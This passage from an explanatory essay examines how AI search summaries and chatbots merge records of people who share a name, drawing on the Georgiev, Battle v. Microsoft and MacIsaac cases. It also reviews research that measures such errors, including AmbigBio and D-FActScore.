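If the duty applies, an assistant would need to do more than add "possibly" to a conviction found under the applicant's name. The Third Circuit now judges accuracy by how a reasonable reader would understand a report, according to WBK's *3rd Circuit Adopts “Reasonable Reader” Standard for Credit Report Accuracy*. The court chose that test partly because landlords and employers also read credit reports and may know less about them than lenders do. An assistant that had the applicant's age would have to compare it with the age in the court record, and leave the conviction out if it could not link the record to the applicant.

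Coverage would also give the applicant rights. The Act lets people request the information in their files and requires a company to investigate disputed entries, generally within 30 days. Cortez knew about the false alerts when she applied to rent an apartment in 2006, so she could warn the landlord before he read her report, and he accepted her. An applicant whose landlord privately consults a chatbot may never learn that there was an error to explain.

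## A professor given a terrorist's record: Battle v. Microsoft

TransUnion sent its false alerts to businesses that bought its reports, but a search engine can show the same kind of mistake to anyone. In June 2021 a former colleague emailed Hristo Georgiev, a Bulgarian software engineer working in Switzerland, to tell him that a Google search for his name showed his photograph above a description of a serial killer.

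### The engineer in the killer's panel

The photograph was in a *knowledge panel*, a box that Google generates automatically to give a "quick snapshot" of a topic (Google, *About knowledge panels*). Search Engine Journal's *Google Knowledge Panel Shows Wrong Man as Serial Killer* quotes the panel's text, which described "Hristo Bogdanov Georgiev, also known as The Sadist", who murdered five people between 1974 and 1980. The panel linked to a Wikipedia article that had no picture of the engineer. According to Recode (2021), a careful reader of that article would have learned that the killer died by firing squad decades earlier.

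Google attributed the error to its automated systems but did not explain how they had linked the two men. Georgiev suspected the shared name was the cause, The Next Web reported in *A Google algorithm misidentified a software engineer as a serial killer* (2021). Eni Mustafaraj, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, told Recode that such errors often occur when a system mismatches information from two sources, in this case an image and an article. According to Google's help page, panel images can come from anywhere on the web.

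Search Engine Journal suggested that the software may also have matched the two men because both were from Bulgaria. If so, it used a second identifier, but a country narrows the possible matches very little. In Tangermann's *Google Algorithm Accuses Random Guy of Being a Serial Killer*, Georgiev says there are "literally hundreds of other people with my name".

Google apologised and removed the photograph within hours, after several people had reported it and the story had spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The panel may have been up for weeks by then.

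The panel's text was true of the killer, and its photograph showed a man named Hristo Georgiev, but putting them together falsely implied that he was the killer. American newspapers have lost cases over similar mistakes. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) describes one from Arkansas, where a newspaper reported the indictment of a lawyer named Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a photograph of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh because the paper had been negligent.

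### The professor and the prisoner

Two years after Georgiev's panel, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, produced a paragraph that combined details about two men. One was Jeffery Battle of Laurel, Maryland, an Air Force veteran who ran a business called Battle Enterprises and taught as an adjunct professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. He called himself "the Aerospace Professor", and in May 2023 he was promoting an autobiography with that title.

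The other was Jeffrey Leon Battle, one of the "Portland Seven", a group that tried to join the Taliban and fight American troops in Afghanistan after the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Sentenced in Terrorism Conspiracy*, he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to wage war against the United States. In November 2003, aged 33, he received an 18-year sentence.

The two men's first names differ only in the order of two letters, and people easily miss the difference. *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), a notice of the case by the law firm Akin Gump, spells the professor's first name "Jeffrey", which is the other man's spelling. The middle name was a far better way to tell them apart.

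### Bing's summary, sentence by sentence

Bing displayed a short AI summary above its search results for "Jeffery Battle". Browning reproduces the summary from the professor's complaint. It began with accurate details about the professor. It identified Jeffery Battle, "also known as The Aerospace Professor", as the head of Battle Enterprises and a subsidiary, then listed his Air Force service, his post at Embry-Riddle, his master's degree in business administration and his two bachelor's degrees.

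The next sentence, which began "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", gave his crimes as seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. This was roughly true of Jeffrey Leon Battle, although the *Los Angeles Times* reported that he pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war, not to waging it. The last sentence began with "He" and listed two more years in prison for refusing to testify before a grand jury. That also points to Jeffrey Battle, who had refused to cooperate with the authorities.

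"However" implies that what follows qualifies what came before, and a prison sentence can qualify a distinguished career only if both belong to the same man. The surname alone also implies this, because readers take it to mean the person whose full name the paragraph has already given. By writing only "Battle", Bing left out "Jeffrey Leon", which would have shown that the sentence was about somebody else. The *Washington Post* similarly left out Harry Kennedy's middle initials.

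Writing "A different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle" would have made it clear that the paragraph described two people. Giving the year he was sentenced might also have worked, since a man who began an eighteen-year term in 2003 would have had little time to build the career described earlier in the paragraph. Deleting "However" would not have been enough, because the shared surname and paragraph would still have implied one man.

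Nobody has published a record of how Bing composed the paragraph. Most likely, its search returned pages about both men and its language model treated them as pages about one man, an example of name-only matching. The conviction was real, but its connection to the professor was false.

The law professor Eugene Volokh ran the search in the week after Battle sued. His post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, reports that Bing displayed the combined account "at least sometimes". His search is important evidence because it shows that Bing gave the summary to people other than Battle. The 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion* could not show that anyone else had received the alerts in their files.

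### How a list of results differs

Before AI summaries, a search for "Jeffery Battle" might have returned the professor's website and, below it, a Wikipedia article about Jeffrey Leon Battle, each with its own title and link. Nothing in the results would have stated that both pages were about one man. A hurried reader could have assumed so, but the reader would have been the one making the connection, as the hairdresser's friends did with the caption in *Newstead*.

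Bing's summary explicitly linked the professor to the terrorist's record and named his employer and his company, so people who knew him had little reason to think it was about anyone else. Battle would therefore have found it much easier to prove identification than Harold Newstead did.

Microsoft could have pointed to two features of the page that might have warned a reader, but neither would have helped much. One was a label, quoted in BCLP's *AI & Your Business* (2024), a note by a law firm that often defends libel suits. It disclosed that the summary "was generated using AI based on multiple online sources". The other was a link to the Wikipedia article about the other man, which gave his middle name and the different spelling. The label didn't indicate that the sources might concern different people, and "multiple online sources" may even have sounded reassuring. A reader who followed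 the link would have found an article confirming the conviction, and would have had to notice a small difference in spelling to realise that it was about someone else.

BCLP calls a merged record of this kind "libel by juxtaposition".

### Whether Section 230 would protect Microsoft

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 might have blocked the claim. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user of a social network posts a libel, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. Volokh doubted that this immunity would cover Bing's summary.

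His argument begins with the word "another", which limits the immunity to information that somebody else provided. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a company that helps create a statement cannot treat it as wholly someone else's.

Volokh then argues that the defamatory information was the connection between the two men. The accounts of the professor's career and the other man's conviction were both accurate, and only their combination was false. As far as Volokh knew, no other website had connected the two men, so Bing had no outside source for the connection. Microsoft could have disproved this by finding a page that had already confused them.

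The last step relies on decisions that deny immunity to a company that "materially contributes" to what makes the content unlawful. This summary was defamatory because it combined information about the two men, and Bing made that combination. On this argument, Battle was suing Microsoft over Microsoft's own statement.

In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can protect someone who selects and reposts material from others. Volokh accepts that this would cover a website operator who quoted one page about a professor and another about a criminal with the same name. But he doubts the operator would be immune if he joined the quotations so that they appeared to describe one man, because the libel would come from what the operator had added. Volokh sees no reason to treat software differently.

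Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, takes the same view more confidently. He thinks a company "certainly" contributes to the unlawful content when its chatbot makes an accusation from text that contains none. The decisions he cites for the test come from other parts of the country, so they would not have bound a federal judge in Maryland.

Microsoft's best reply would probably have been that Bing had created nothing of substance, since all the facts came from other people's pages. Search engines have always selected, shortened and arranged such material, and a list of results also puts pages about two namesakes on one screen. On this view, a summary goes only slightly further by adding the few words needed to connect the material. If those words were enough to remove the immunity, every service that condenses several sources might lose it, including careful ones.

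The linking words mattered more than this reply suggests, because they added the claim that the professor had gone to prison, which was in none of the sources. The number of words a company adds is a poor measure of its contribution. For example, deleting "not" from "he did not steal the painting" adds no words but turns a denial into an accusation.

Volokh's argument would also leave careful services with more protection than the objection suggests. If a newspaper had wrongly identified the professor as the convicted man and Bing had summarised its article faithfully, the falsehood would have come from the newspaper, and Microsoft would have had a much stronger claim to immunity.

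Georgiev's panel is a harder case because Google added no sentence of its own and only placed one person's photograph beside text about another. That placement conveyed something false that neither source contained, so Volokh's reasoning could extend to it. But it is closer to how search engines arrange every list of results, and a court might reasonably hesitate to treat it as creating information.

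### What Battle told Microsoft

Even without immunity, Microsoft would have been liable only if Battle proved fault. Volokh thought Battle would have to show at least negligence, and perhaps actual malice. It therefore mattered whether Battle had warned the company and how it responded.

According to Browning's account of the complaint, Battle used Bing's form for reporting a concern, received a case number and exchanged emails with the Bing team. The false results disappeared at various times but came back with different web addresses or in other places connected with his book. By early June 2023 he was getting only generic acknowledgements. On 23 June a lawyer sent Microsoft a formal demand to stop, with a deadline of 3 July. On 7 July Battle sued in federal court in Maryland, representing himself.

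If that account is right, Battle has a stronger claim than the first false summary alone would have given him. Probably nobody at Microsoft knew that the two men were different people before he complained, but the company was then told so repeatedly. Microsoft could use the temporary removals to show that it had tried to correct the error, while Battle could argue that staff would not have removed the results unless they understood what was wrong.

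The results may have come back because Microsoft removed individual pages or summaries without changing how the software matched the names. That would explain why each removal lasted only until Bing generated a new answer, but it is a guess, since no evidence about it became public.

Battle sought $25 million in actual damages, plus punitive damages. He claimed that he had stopped marketing his book and his business, that the police might detain him by mistake, and that his family needed to move. He also asked for the false information to stay out of Bing's results "in perpetuity", according to the research project Knowing Machines. With later additions, the lawsuit contained seven claims, including libel, negligence, assault and product liability. Volokh thought the complaint had various flaws, but that a properly framed claim might be serious. He knew of only one earlier American lawsuit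 over libel by AI, *Walters v. OpenAI*.

### How a Microsoft account ended the court case

In June 2024, eleven months after Battle sued, Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to *arbitration*, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Microsoft relied on the terms of an account that Battle had opened in December 2003, long before Bing had AI summaries. Its request did not depend on whether the summary was defamatory.

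In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*, dated 23 October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland granted the request. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby considered whether Battle had agreed to arbitrate and whether the agreement covered his claims. Microsoft presented evidence that nobody could open or keep using an account without accepting its terms, and Battle offered nothing to contradict it. The terms defined a dispute "as broad as it can be", covering any claim about Microsoft's services under any legal theory, except some intellectual property claims. The services included Bing and Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

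Battle objected that Microsoft had introduced new terms after he sued. He had clicked to acknowledge an update on 12 October 2023, three months into the case, but the judge found that he had also accepted the August 2022 version, whose arbitration clause was materially the same. Battle also argued that Microsoft had given up its right to arbitrate during their earlier correspondence, but the judge found nothing in the messages to support this.

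The judge described Battle's claims as arising from his own use of Bing and Copilot, which is an odd description of a libel claim. The summary harmed Battle because other people could read it, and it would have harmed him just as much if he had never used a Microsoft product. The judge did not address this in the opinion. A lawyer might have argued the point, but the result could well have been the same, because the clause was broad and a complaint about what Bing shows other people is still a complaint about Bing.

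The reasoning applies only to people who accepted Microsoft's terms, because the opinion quotes the rule that nobody has to arbitrate a dispute without having agreed to do so. If Lorna Tavish the bookkeeper had no Microsoft account, the company could not use these terms to keep her out of court. Two people could therefore have identical complaints about the same summary, yet one could go to court while the other had to arbitrate because of an email account opened twenty years earlier.

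Battle could still obtain a remedy in arbitration. The terms let the arbitrator award him the same damages as a court could, and order Microsoft to do or stop doing something if the order was limited to his own claim. The arbitrator could not grant relief that would affect other people. The arbitrator could therefore probably order Microsoft to correct the summary about Battle, but probably not to change how Bing matches names for everyone.

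The greater loss was that arbitration would leave the legal questions unsettled for later claimants. An arbitrator's decision binds only the parties to that dispute, and courts can review it only on limited grounds. It would not settle for anyone else whether Section 230 covers a false connection between two namesakes, or whether ignoring repeated complaints is enough to prove fault. Judge Griggsby mentioned neither question in her opinion. She put the court case on hold and rejected Battle's request for an injunction as moot, without deciding whether he deserved one.

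When Browning published his article in January 2026, the dispute was still in arbitration, and no court had ruled on whether Microsoft had defamed Battle.

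## A musician given another man's convictions: Ashley MacIsaac and Google

In December 2025, a Google AI Overview attributed an obscure Newfoundland man's sexual offences to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Bing made the opposite mistake when it attributed a notorious man's record to a little-known professor.

MacIsaac, who was 50 at the time, comes from Cape Breton Island in Nova Scotia. He became famous in the 1990s for playing traditional Celtic tunes in a loud rock style and has won a Juno, Canada's main music award. His song "Sleepy Maggie" was a Canadian hit in 1995, according to Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview*.

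### The cancelled concert

MacIsaac had offered to headline a concert on 19 December for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Godin explains in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that MacIsaac wanted to support First Nations in a dispute with the provincial government over their rights.

Before the concert, members of the community saw an AI Overview about MacIsaac and complained to the organisers. According to his account in Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, it stated that he had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. None of this was true. His only notable criminal case ended in 2001 with an absolute discharge for marijuana possession.

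The band council cancelled the concert. In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac says the chief wrote, "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions". MacIsaac did not know what the chief meant.

When the council discovered the mistake, it apologised publicly. In a statement quoted by Godin, it attributed the decision to "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" and called the incident a case of mistaken identity. MacIsaac welcomed the apology but did not want to play straight away. So many people had shared the accusation that he doubted anyone could correct it within a week, and he did not want to bring the community bad publicity.

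### Google's response

The false statements had disappeared from the AI Overview by the time the story reached the press. Wendy Manton, a spokesperson for Google Canada, said that the summaries change frequently and that the company uses cases where they "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve its systems. She did not say which pages the software had misread or how.

Accounts differ on whether Google apologised. The Canadian Press' short early report, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), says MacIsaac told them it had. The longer version on Global News omits this and quotes Manton instead. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that MacIsaac's lawsuit, filed two months later, alleged that Google had not admitted responsibility, contacted him, or offered an apology or retraction.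 The lawsuit better reflects his position because he had had time to consider it with a lawyer. He may at first have mistaken Manton's statement for an apology, but that is a guess.

### The same name, or only the same surname

Reports also differ on how much of MacIsaac's name the other man shared. mxdwn's *Ashley MacIsaac Cancels Show After AI Claims He's a Sex Offender* (2025) describes "another person of the same name", and Godin mentions someone with "a similar name". The Canadian Press reported in December that the two men had the same last name, and repeated this in *Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files defamation lawsuit against Google* (2026). National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) describes a Newfoundland man "with the same surname".

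The evidence suggests that the two men shared only a surname. The Canadian Press interviewed MacIsaac, whereas mxdwn retold a story from the music magazine NME and wrongly reported in its headline that MacIsaac had cancelled the show himself. A writer could easily shorten "the same last name" to "the same name", but a reporter who knew that both men were called Ashley MacIsaac would be very unlikely to leave that out, because it would be the most obvious explanation for the error. However, the Canadian Press relied on what MacIsaac had learned, and Google has not confirmed it.

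The two men shared only a surname, so the other man's first name was enough to show that the record belonged to somebody else. If they had shared a full name, the error would have been name-only matching like TransUnion's. But TransUnion's software compared first names as well as surnames, so even it should have rejected this match.

The software may never have compared the two men's first names, because newspaper court reports usually give a defendant's full name once and then use only the surname. Many retrieval systems split a page into passages and give the language model only those that seem most relevant. A passage from the middle of such a report might read "MacIsaac was sentenced to five years", and a model answering a question about Ashley MacIsaac could easily take it to be about him. Both men also had ties to Atlantic Canada, which may have made the match seem more plausible. Nobody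 outside Google can confirm this explanation.

Matching by surname puts far more people at risk than matching by full name, and relatives are most at risk. If an assistant attributes a man's conviction to his sister, their town will probably match too, and perhaps their street, so the details that usually tell two people apart may seem to confirm the mistake.

This error is also harder to excuse than the *Daily Express*'s. The newspaper could plead that it had never heard of the second Harold Newstead, but Google's software had the first name of the man it was asked about, and the articles very probably gave the offender's first name. It could have compared the two without further research.

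### Why fame did not protect him

The press has written about MacIsaac for three decades, and material about the better-known person usually displaces material about the other. This makes a substitution unlikely, but it does much less to prevent a merged record, because one passage about the other man is enough to cause it. Godin reports that the false information appeared in MacIsaac's biography, which suggests a merged record.

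Accurate profiles and reviews of MacIsaac also did not contradict the accusation. They describe his albums and stage act, and journalists don't write that a musician has never been convicted of internet luring unless somebody has claimed that he has. A model could therefore have a hundred such articles in its training data and still have no evidence against the convictions.

The wording of a search could make this worse. If a concert organiser searched for his name with a word such as "convictions", few pages about the fiddler would match, so crime articles about another MacIsaac could rank near the top despite the fiddler's fame. The reports do not include the wording of the searches at Sipekne'katik, so this may not have been the cause there.

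His reputation for scandal may also have made the accusation easier to believe and people less likely to check it. In 1997 he discussed his sex life with a reporter and exposed himself on an American talk show, and in 1999 he ended a Halifax concert with an obscene rant that lost him other bookings. "Locals had believed the information," he told Godin.

### The $1.5 million claim

In February 2026, MacIsaac sued Google LLC in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least $1.5 million, including punitive damages for what he called the company's "cavalier and indifferent response". The National Post describes the main arguments.

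MacIsaac's first claim was that Google had published the false statements itself. His lawyers argued that a court would punish Google if a human spokesperson had made the same accusations, and that using software should not reduce its liability. His fame would have been less of an obstacle than in the United States, because Canadian law does not require public figures to prove actual malice.

He also sought to hold Google liable for "foreseeable republication". When someone who has read a defamatory statement repeats it to others, the original publisher can be liable for the resulting harm if the repetition was a natural and foreseeable consequence. MacIsaac needed this argument because his clearest loss was indirect. Google showed the summary to members of the community, they complained, and the council then cancelled the concert. Without the argument, Google might have said it was responsible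 only for what the first readers thought of him.

The argument looks fairly strong on these facts. People often look up a performer before an event, and anyone who reads that he is a sex offender is likely to warn the organisers. Google could have replied that the council should have checked such a serious claim before acting on it, but the company offers summaries so that people can get an answer without reading the source pages, and it had good reason to expect that some people wouldn't read them.

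In his third argument, MacIsaac treated the AI Overview as a defective product. He alleged that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that the Overview could return false information and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Google's notice that "AI responses may include mistakes" would have supported the first claim, but Google could also have cited it as a warning to readers. The second claim would have been harder to prove because every such system makes some mistakes. He would probably have needed to show that a practical change, such as comparing first names, would have prevented this one.

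Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, found it "hard to imagine" that Google could avoid responsibility as the publisher of an AI Overview. Search engines in Canada have relied on *Crookes v. Newton*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2011 that linking to a defamatory statement does not publish it, unless the link repeats or endorses the statement. But Google's software writes the text of an AI Overview.

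Google had already lost a Quebec case about links. Earlier in 2026, the province's Court of Appeal ordered it to pay a businessman $1.5 million because it had kept indexing a page that falsely said he had been convicted of child molestation, even after he proved he had no such conviction. Winkler expected the ruling to have little influence elsewhere because it depended on Quebec's Civil Code. It would have been a poor fit for MacIsaac's case anyway, because Google lost in Quebec for ignoring a warning, whereas the statements about MacIsaac were gone within days of his learning about them. He had to show that Google was liable for publishing them in the first place.

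### How the lawsuit ended

No court ruled on MacIsaac's claims. He ended the lawsuit in July by filing a notice of discontinuance, CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) reported on 18 August. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) gives the date as 29 July and adds that the notice contained no further details, which is standard. Neither MacIsaac nor Google answered Ridder's questions.

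Nobody has said publicly why MacIsaac withdrew. The two sides may have settled privately, but neither CBC nor Ridder reports a settlement. He may also have withdrawn because of money. Ridder notes that MacIsaac filed for bankruptcy in 2000 and nearly did so again in 2020, but does not suggest that this explains the withdrawal. MacIsaac had said in December that he could not afford a lawsuit that might last years. But several law firms had shown interest in representing him for free, according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), and he had chosen a Toronto lawyer, Gabriel Latner. Even with a free lawyer, he would have faced some financial risk, because a claimant who loses in Ontario usually has to pay part of the other side's legal costs.

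The withdrawal is also poor evidence that his case was weak. Google had not filed a defence when Search Engine Journal covered the claim, so that coverage did not include its answer to the accusations. Winkler had hoped for a trial because he thought the facts suited a test case. The withdrawal left Canada without a ruling on false AI summaries, although a court in Munich has ruled on such a summary.

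### A summary that mentions the error

National Post found that by May 2026, Google's AI Overviews for searches that included MacIsaac's name mentioned the false statements about him and their removal. A search about the Newfoundland man's offences produced a warning that people had wrongly linked them to the musician.

The most likely reason is that the mistake had become news. Once dozens of articles about MacIsaac described the false accusation, a summary based on pages about him would naturally include it. Google may instead have added the warnings deliberately, but it did not answer the newspaper's questions.

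The new text is useful to someone who has heard the accusation. A festival organiser who half remembers that MacIsaac was "in trouble for something" will learn that the convictions belong to another man. Deleting the false sentence would not have corrected that impression, and a deleted error can come back, as Battle found with Bing.

But many people who look up MacIsaac just want tour dates and have never heard the accusation. They now find his name beside a list of sexual offences. Even a clear denial connects the two in their minds, and someone who reads only the first few words may miss the denial and remember the offences. MacIsaac made a similar complaint about Google's notices: "Small disclaimers aren't what people see when you type in a name".

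The correction is most useful when the question is about crime. Anyone who asks whether MacIsaac has convictions, or searches for the other man's offences, is at real risk of confusing the two and should see it. A general account of MacIsaac's career could leave it out, or at least put it well below the music. But software that summarises recent news will tend to put the scandal first, because the news has focused on it.

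### What a private person would have lacked

MacIsaac told National Post that he sued partly to protect people without his public profile, "Joe Smith or whoever else". His own profile helped him. The Canadian Press covered his complaint within a week of the cancellation, and reporters then asked Google for comment. Lawyers from around the world offered to help. Battle, by contrast, had complained through Bing's reporting form and received a case number.

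The press coverage also gave later AI Overviews reliable sources for explaining the mix-up. If Google's software attributed a stranger's convictions to Lorna Tavish the bookkeeper, newspapers would probably not report the mistake. Google might remove the false sentence if she complained, but the web would still have no page stating that she and the convicted woman were different people.

He could also identify a specific loss, because the council had cancelled a scheduled concert and the chief told him why in writing. That message was evidence that other people had read the summary and that he had lost work because of it. Most of the people in the *TransUnion* case had no such evidence, and a private person seldom would, because a landlord who rejects an applicant or an employer who doesn't call back rarely gives a reason.

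MacIsaac could trace only part of the damage. Global News reported that he suspected, but did not know, that the same misinformation had led to the cancellation of a concert in Mexico earlier in 2025.

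## Measuring mixed-up biographies: the AmbigBio experiment

The court cases show how a merged record can harm someone, but not how often assistants produce one. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, an early attempt to measure this, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University asked five language models for biographies under names that several people share. They found that a common test of factual accuracy could give a perfect score to a biography of someone who never existed.

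### Five hundred shared names

When several people share a name, Wikipedia often has a disambiguation page that links to an article about each of them. Chiang and Lee randomly sampled 500 names from these pages, with an average of 4.6 articles per name, and called the sample *AmbigBio*.

The researchers split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages. For each name, a search program retrieved the five passages that best matched the query "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. On average, those five passages covered 2.2 people with that name. The researchers then gave the model the passages, two worked examples, and an instruction to write an accurate, engaging and concise biography, using only the passages and citing them.

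The researchers kept each article's title, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model often had a label showing which person a passage was about. Every run used retrieved passages, so the experiment does not show how the models would perform from memory.

Four of the five models were open, meaning that anyone could download them. These were Vicuna-7b, Tulu-v2-13b, and two sizes of Llama-2-chat, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The fifth was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of ChatGPT.

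Wikipedia has articles about two men named Dick Hanley. One was a swimmer born in 1936, and the other was an American football figure who died in 1970. The smaller Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the swimmer's birth year with the football figure's death year. Another generated biography began with John Hemming, a Vancouver-born historian and explorer of the Amazon, but included a second John Hemming's grammar school and a third's physics degree from Oxford. Both biographies are merged records, and a reader who knew none of these men would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

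### Why a merged biography passes the usual test

FActScore, published in 2023, is a common measure of the accuracy of a long answer. It splits the answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of these facts that Wikipedia supports.

The Dick Hanley biography scores 100 percent on FActScore. The article about the swimmer supports the year of birth, and the article about the football figure supports the year of death. Because FActScore checks each fact separately, it doesn't test whether the two dates belong to the same man.

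Checking citations has the same weakness. *Citation recall* measures the share of sentences that have a citation supporting them. Every sentence in a merged biography could pass, so a model could cite perfectly and still merge two people. The five models' biographies did not often pass in full, since only 55 to 73 percent of their sentences had proper support.

Chiang and Lee therefore changed FActScore to take account of whom a reader would think each fact was about. Their version, D-FActScore, works as follows:

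1. Split the biography into atomic facts, as before.
2. Group the facts by person, using only the wording of the biography. Two facts go in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they were about the same person.
3. For each group, find the Wikipedia article that best matches its facts.
4. Check every fact in the group against that article and no other.
5. Divide the number of supported facts, across all groups, by the total number of facts.

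The second step relies on the reader's understanding, as the courts did in *Hulton* and *Newstead*.

### Six claims about two women

The two Lorna Tavishes show how the scores differ. Suppose both women have Wikipedia articles and an assistant writes: "Lorna Tavish lives in Duluth and works as a bookkeeper for a building firm. She has a conviction for shoplifting and another for tax evasion, which the press reported widely." The passage contains six claims.

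| Claim | True of | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in Duluth | Bookkeeper | Supported | Supported |
| She is a bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | Supported | Supported |
| She works for a building firm | Bookkeeper | Supported | Supported |
| She has a conviction for shoplifting | Bookkeeper | Supported | Supported |
| She has a conviction for tax evasion | Actor | Supported | Not supported |
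| The press reported the tax conviction widely | Actor | Supported | Not supported |
| **Score** | | **6 ÷ 6 = 100%** | **4 ÷ 6 = 67%** |

A reader would think the passage described one woman, so D-FActScore puts all six claims into one group. The bookkeeper's article supports four of them and the actor's article supports two, so it uses the bookkeeper's article and rejects the two claims about tax.

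If the assistant had attributed the tax conviction to "a different Lorna Tavish", a reader would have understood that the text described two women. The claims would then form a group of four and a group of two, each checked against the right article, and the D-FActScore would be (4 + 2) ÷ 6, or 100 percent, without the assistant having to leave anything out.

D-FActScore can't detect a substitution, however. If a landlord asked about the bookkeeper and received six true claims about the actor, the claims would form one group, the actor's article would support all of them, and the score would be 100 percent. This did not affect the AmbigBio results, because the prompts contained only a name, so a biography of anyone with that name was acceptable. The experiment therefore measured merged records but not substitutions.

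The score also gives every claim the same weight. The biographies in the study contained about 21 claims on average, so one false claim that someone was convicted of terrorism would lower the score by less than five points. A summary as damaging as the one Bing wrote about Jeffery Battle could score well if it were long enough.

### What the scores showed

Chiang and Lee hired three freelance fact-checkers to score 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. The fact-checkers also counted how many people a reader would think each biography described, and how many people its facts were actually about. The table gives the averages.

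| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The difference between the two scores is roughly the share of claims that were true of a namesake but not of the person the biography appeared to describe. For Llama it was about 16 points, or three claims in a typical biography. Llama's biographies nearly always read as if they were about one person, although their facts came from 1.7 people on average. The difference was only about 6 points for ChatGPT, whose responses usually made clear that several people shared the name and described them separately.

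The two scores also ranked the models differently, so choosing between them by FActScore would have favored the one that merged people more. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it tended to copy sentences from the passages, and each copied sentence is accurate on its own. Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at keeping people separate, so it scored higher on D-FActScore.

These figures don't measure the percentage of biographies that contained a merged record. A 16-point difference could mean that a few biographies were thoroughly mixed up or that most contained a few stray facts.

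The researchers then used OpenAI models in place of human fact-checkers to score biographies for all 500 names. The larger Llama model scored 86.4 percent on D-FActScore and the smaller one 86.0 percent, so a model about five times the size was hardly better at keeping namesakes apart. The automated scores were too high. On the 100 Llama biographies that people had also checked, the automated D-FActScore was 8 points above the human one, so the automated scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measurements.

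Including shared names in the worked examples had no consistent effect on scores. ChatGPT's score rose slightly, from 94.3 to 95.2 percent, while Tulu's fell from 90.2 to 88.5. This may be because the answer in each example described only one person, so the examples didn't show how to write about two.

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) had more success in *AmbigDocs* with examples that did demonstrate this. They built 36,098 questions about people, places and other things that share a name, and gave the models passages about each one. GPT-4 merged different things in about 21 percent of its answers, but in only 13 percent after seeing two examples whose answers named each thing separately. Asked when "Senator Grundy" had served, the smallest Llama model combined Felix and Joseph Grundy into one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

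### How strongly a famous person attracts the name

Fame had little apparent effect on which person the models described in AmbigBio. Chiang and Lee looked at biographies that described only one person even though the source passages covered several. The models chose the person whose Wikipedia article had the most views in only 45 to 55 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected from a random choice between two people. They had been given passages about both people, and the prompt did not favour either.

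Without such passages, a model can favor a famous person much more strongly. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) tested early language models that only continued a piece of text. Given just the word "Donald", GPT2-XL assigned "Trump" a 70.8 percent probability of coming next. The probability rose to 99.0 percent after "A new report from CNN says that Donald". It was still 34.1 percent after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", where the name could belong to anyone. Shwartz and colleagues called such associations *latent name artifacts*.

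Context changed which famous person the model chose. In a sentence about the news, the most likely word after "Marco" was "Rubio", but in a sentence about a new biography it was "Polo". Adding a second identifier to disambiguate a name may therefore move a model from one well-known person to another without reaching the obscure one. The effect also depended on the training text. An earlier model trained on fiction rarely completed a first name with a current politician's surname.

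A lesser-known person can be mistaken for a better-known namesake even when the surrounding text makes it clear who is meant. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2021) tested eight programs that link names in a text to Wikipedia articles. On its ShadowLink test, the best program scored only 0.35 out of 1 when the text was about the less common bearer of a name, while people scored about 0.96 on an easier version with two choices. The programs did far better on obscure subjects whose names were usually unambiguous, so the main difficulty was the better-known namesake, not obscurity.

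Having every relevant page does not solve the problem either. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) used the WhoQA test to ask models about a property, such as occupation, that applied to several Wikipedia subjects with the same name. GPT-3.5 answered 97.9 percent of the questions correctly when it had a passage about one subject at a time, but it gave the complete set of answers only 36.0 percent of the time when it had all the passages together.

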